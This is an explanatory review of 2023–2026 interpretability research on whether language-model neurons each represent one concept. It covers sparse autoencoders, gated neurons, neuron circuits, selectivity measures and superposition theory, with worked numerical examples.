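A random network can pass on sparse structure already in its input. If x = Mz and a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is (WM)z, which has the same feature strengths z but new feature directions. ReLUs make this less exact, but in small experiments random networks with ReLUs preserved or increased sparse structure. An SAE trained on a random network's activations may therefore recover true features of the text, such as which word is present. A good SAE score does not show that training created the features or that the model uses them.

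Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models, and they found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words activate each unit. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, they mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also report that, in earlier work, Bricken and colleagues (2023) could distinguish trained from random one-layer models by their description scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

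Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the model, fixing either the units' directions or their activation patterns at random values and training the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts from a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's behaviour. These three scores therefore hardly distinguish learned directions from random ones. The result does not show that trained directions are meaningless, because the parts that remained trainable may have learned something useful.

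### Using several units for one concept

SAEs could still be useful if concepts correspond to combinations of units. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask which sets ReLU units can pick out. One unit divides the space along a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a cluster surrounded by others. In a plane, three units can isolate the cluster if their boundaries form a triangle around it and a point counts as inside only when all three fire.

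Some concepts can't be separated by any such combination. If the surrounding clusters together form one concept, a region that requires several units to fire can't contain them all without also containing the cluster in the middle, because the region is convex however many units are added. The same problem can arise in hierarchies, where a specific concept may lie among the other examples of a general one. Zhang and colleagues prove which sets suitable units could separate, but they don't establish whether training finds those units.

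## How often do neurons in real networks stand for one thing?

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models because the models' neurons seemed to mix too many features to study one by one. In 2026, several groups re-examined those neurons with better tools and found much less mixing than researchers had reported in 2023. The groups did not all use the same measure, and much of the later debate is about what each measure counts.

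### The view in 2023

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated features, which is called polysemanticity, is one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread described polysemanticity as "especially severe" in language models and gave it as the reason researchers had failed to understand MLP layers, the layers that contain a language model's neurons.

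Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and according to Cammarata the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, working on a project that Cammarata had started, found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by their most generous measure.

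Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid the problem by training models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with a single active neuron at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. To explain why, they imagine four equally likely contexts, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different word. The model predicts that word with the help of one on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the right word a probability of 1 after A, but otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the mixed neuron gives better predictions, with an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

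Automatic descriptions of neurons improved quickly after that. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. A fine-tuned model of about the same size wrote the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. This comparison doesn't show how much the neurons mix features, because an expert and a model may be equally bad at describing a neuron that mixes several.

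### Gated neurons and their two signs

Most of the neurons in the newer studies are gated units of the SwiGLU type described earlier. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Suppose g = 3 and u = −2. SiLU(g) is 2.86 and the activation is −5.7, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. If g = −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed, SiLU(g) is −0.14 and the activation is only 0.28.

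A gated neuron can therefore have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts each one separately. This affects the totals because a neuron with one function on its positive side and an unrelated function on its negative side counts as two clean poles. A ReLU neuron has only one pole. Allen-Zhu and Li's network pairs each neuron with a mirror image, so a specialised unit has two poles, but both belong to the same feature, one for its positive strengths and one for its negative strengths.

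### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's units that carries out a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many neurons and how many sparse autoencoder units a circuit needs in Llama 3.1 8B. In their main task, the model had to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Some sentences had another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons that most influenced the choice of verb, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs.

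They tested a circuit by setting every unit outside it to its average activation. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the difference is zero when every unit is at its average. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their averages and leaving everything else running. If this leaves a difference of 0.2, the circuit's completeness score is 0.2/4, or 0.05, where a perfect circuit would score 0.

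About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, matching autoencoder units. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of the whole MLP layer, which is the sum of the neurons' output vectors. Circuits built from the entries of that sum were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because each activation passes through its own non-linear function, which gives the neuron axes the privileged status described earlier, while the entries of the sum do not. The earlier comparisons also used a noisier method to estimate each unit's influence. A newer method, which replaces the non-linear steps with linear approximations, closed the remaining gap.

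In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

Both experiments measure effects on the output, which can show that a task depends on few neurons but not how many tasks depend on each neuron. A neuron that helps with verb agreement in these sentences might do something unrelated in computer code, and a circuit of 200 such neurons would still be small and faithful.

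### One main job per pole

In an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The audits led to an estimate that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Results were similar for other models with up to trillions of parameters.

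If 90 per cent of poles stand mainly for one thing and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, both poles will do so in about 81 per cent of neurons. In some of those neurons, the two poles would still stand for unrelated things.

The estimate concerns selectivity, meaning which inputs make a neuron fire, and it depends on the cut-off below which activations are ignored. One neuron in the essay fires most strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for stories about other voyages and for steam engines, so lowering the cut-off changes the count from one thing to several related things. Cammarata says that weak activations mostly add related things like these. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

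Some neurons seemed to respond to a second, unrelated feature only because of flaws in the tools used to interpret them. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, also fired in places that seemed unrelated to ships, but the next word was often "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Similar flaws may also have lowered the 2023 scores, so the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects both better tools and different models, and does not measure progress on a single scale.

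### Growth instead of packing

Cammarata also proposes an alternative to superposition as the cause of mixed neurons. In what the essay calls recursive generalization, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and adds related things as training goes on. In one example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now explains the cat-and-car neuron by a V shape shared by cats and cars.

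Sparse coding theory allows for this kind of growth, because a neuron that fires for one feature also gains weight on any feature that tends to occur alongside it. Texts that contain "diy" often contain "do it yourself" too, so gradient descent could link the two in this way. If so, the growth occurs because the features aren't independent, contrary to the theory's assumption, and a network could mix its neurons like this no matter how many spare dimensions it had.

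In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They presented it as superposition, a way of storing the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

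Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The number of neurons had not changed, so a shortage of neurons cannot have been why the original layer was hard to interpret. Versions of the improved network spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had several neurons for particular kinds.

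This fits Elhage and colleagues' toy models, which packed independent features together but, when room was short, merged features that usually occurred together. Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example can be adapted to show the same thing. Suppose that A and B are each followed by word 1 or word 2, and C and D by word 3 or word 4, with equal probability. A neuron that fires for A and B gives a loss of 0.69, one that fires for A alone gives 1.17, and one that fires for A and C gives 1.39. When contexts resemble each other in what follows them, a network short of neurons does best with coarse concepts, and arbitrary mixtures give a higher loss than leaving a context out.

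The claim that the concepts in a mixture are related still depends on people's judgement. People can find some link between most pairs of things, and a V shape is common in photographs. Watching the offshoots form during training, as Cammarata did, gives better evidence than looking for a link afterwards. Asking raters to also judge randomly paired concepts would show how often they find links that did not come from training.

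### Removing weak activations

In a companion paper to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) quantified some of the essay's claims by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons of a layer into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2, for instance, would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6 per cent.

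Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its effect. These findings can both be true if "highest" refers to a different range of activations in each. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the top 3 per cent would be up to 300 million activations, so an investigator who reads the top few dozen examples sees almost none of them.

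An average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues restored the model's reasoning with what they call double-negative activations, presumably those in which g and u are both negative, as in the example above where the activation was 0.28. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes a group of especially entangled neurons that process syntax in the range where their input is negative and their output small. Discarding weak activations before testing whether neurons each represent one feature may therefore remove the range in which the entangled ones compute.

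Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output, then grouping firings with similar causes and uses into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Modes depend on how the neuron works within the model, so kinds of text that seem unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode. This measure combines selectivity with effect, and it can't be compared directly with the 90 per cent figure.

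They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing a neuron with these predictions undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing it. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

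Detection against random text is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5 per cent of the passages where it fires and 5 per cent of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but would also pick out about 5,000 where it doesn't. The definition Huang and colleagues use is much stricter, because it requires a neuron to fire for everything that refers to a concept and for nothing else.

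### What neurons add to the output

Whatever input activates a neuron, the vector it adds to the residual stream changes only in size and sign. Shone and Dunlap therefore examined these output vectors. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

The "John" neuron described earlier is monosemantic by this measure but polysemantic by selectivity. Choi and colleagues' automatic method described the neuron using the text that makes it fire, and that description does not mention "John". So the 1 per cent rate and the much higher rates from earlier studies can both be right. The words "at once" also matter, because a neuron could promote one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative, but never both together.

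Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. The number of neurons involved in factual recall had been an argument against studying neurons at all, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons without any of them representing a mixture of unrelated things.

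Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) look for mixtures without running the model. They compare a neuron's weights with the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary and compute the kurtosis of the results (the fourth moment after scaling to variance 1), which is also used in the theory. Neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis, because they match a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. But high kurtosis alone does not prove that there is only one concept. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a neuron that matched ten tokens equally and no others would have a kurtosis of about 10,000, while one that matched two unrelated groups of ten would have about 5,000, still far above the value of 3 for Gaussian numbers. Their method rotates the weights to raise the kurtosis, which separates neurons into what they call vocabulary channels. Its success on two language models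 suggests that at least some neurons still combine several directions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions, their strongest examples and their output vectors, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did better at steering the models' behaviour, where they worked about as well as trained methods. A concept can have a neuron that promotes it even if no neuron fires on all the text about that concept and on nothing else.

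### Larger models use more neurons at a time

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2 per cent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through every neuron, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the study found the smallest share of neurons that one can keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9 per cent.

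In all four dense families, the share of neurons in use on each token fell as models grew, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell, so the number in use on each token rose.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
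| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts are totals across all layers, so some of the increase comes from larger models tending to have more layers. The budget is also tighter for a larger model because its loss is usually lower. A loss of 3 may rise by 0.087, while a loss of 2 may rise by only 0.058.

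Each neuron could still have one job despite these numbers, because a larger model might use more clean neurons at a time. But even if we can describe each neuron well, a list of 286,000 of them explains little about one token. Arora and colleagues' circuits are much smaller because they only have to reproduce the choice between two forms of a verb, and because the neurons outside them keep their average activations instead of being set to zero.

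If a model needs 21.5 per cent of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is needed on 21.5 per cent of tokens, or about one in five. Mentions of Colorado or the *Titanic* are far rarer than that. A minority of neurons that are needed on almost every token could raise the average, and both poles contribute to it. Unless these factors explain the high average, many of the activations that the model needs must fall outside the short description of a neuron's main job.

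The model that Tigges and colleagues used has an additional expert that processes every token, and they left that expert untouched. Counting its neurons, inneratom-ai found that their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce the share to 12 per cent for the same loss.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. If those are mostly a few kinds of word, the neuron will activate most strongly on those kinds of word whatever its weights are. To test this in two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means, a clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective with these groups as with the router's, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Nobody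 has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Its router depends much less on which token it receives, so the effect there may be smaller. Routing cannot explain the 90 per cent figure for Qwen3-32B, because it is a dense model and has no router.

### Thresholds, concepts and texts

There is no obviously right cut-off for weak activations or rule for counting concepts. Cammarata concedes that the exact percentage depends on both, for example on whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing, but considers the percentage less important than why things share a neuron. Haider and colleagues' measure counts a neuron for film reviews as polysemantic, which shows how much a different choice can change the result.

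The choice of text matters as much, because neurons can look simple if the sample contains only familiar material. Researchers have known since at least 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the purpose of interpretability is to predict what models do in unfamiliar situations, so tests should include such situations. Suggested inputs include invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, odd tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An explanation should also tell us more about the model's behaviour than we could guess from the prompt.

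No large independent study has yet asked people to label a random sample of poles without knowing what to expect. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim.

Other researchers doubt that the result would matter much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* collects their replies from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, since one can describe most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together. Cammarata agrees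 that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Superposition between the neurons

A model whose neurons each stand for one thing could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression much more because every layer shares it. If the neurons were in superposition as well, interference would add too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also points out that when one method was used to split a model's weights into components, the MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons.

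Arora and colleagues' comparison of activations with layer outputs fits this view. Capturing the same information takes few neurons but about 100 times as many entries of their summed output, which the model adds to the residual stream. But a rotation alone could produce the same difference, because even features at right angles to each other spread over many entries if they don't line up with the axes.

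If Linsefors is right, a neuron receives its input from a space crowded with features and has to detect its own feature despite interference from the others. The earlier calculations with random feature directions describe this situation. A gated neuron has no hard threshold below which its output is zero, so some interference would get through as small activations, most of which could be removed with little effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues' experiment shows this pattern, although small activations could be unimportant for other reasons.

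### What the theorems would need

The theorems on sparse coding are about alignment, which researchers cannot measure for language or photographs because nobody knows the true dictionary. The 2026 studies measure which inputs make neurons fire and what the neurons' outputs do. Neither measurement determines alignment, since the earlier examples showed that a mixed neuron can still be selective and an aligned neuron can misfire.

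All these tests would miss the dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li predict, because the mixtures barely change a neuron's input on natural examples. Raters would not notice them, and a test that sets weak activations to zero would remove any trace of them. To find them, researchers would need to know the true feature directions or use perturbations chosen so that their effects add up across thousands of features.

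Real models also seem to fall outside the conditions of the theorems. Allen-Zhu and Li allow slightly fewer than √d features to be active at once, which is under 100 in a layer with 10,000 features. A layer of 10,000 neurons that needed 21.5 per cent of them on each token would be using 2,150. Several neurons may respond to one feature, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. The theorems also assume independent features and a single hidden layer, whereas a language model's neurons receive inputs that earlier layers have learned to produce, and the features in those inputs depend on one another.

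A more direct test would use artificial data with a known dictionary, including correlated features and features that occur at very different frequencies. Researchers could train a network with several gated layers on it, then apply the methods of 2026 (automatic descriptions, modes and the removal of weak activations) without looking at the dictionary. They could then check how often a pole with "one main job" aligns with one true feature, and how often it aligns with a mixture that only looks like one feature.
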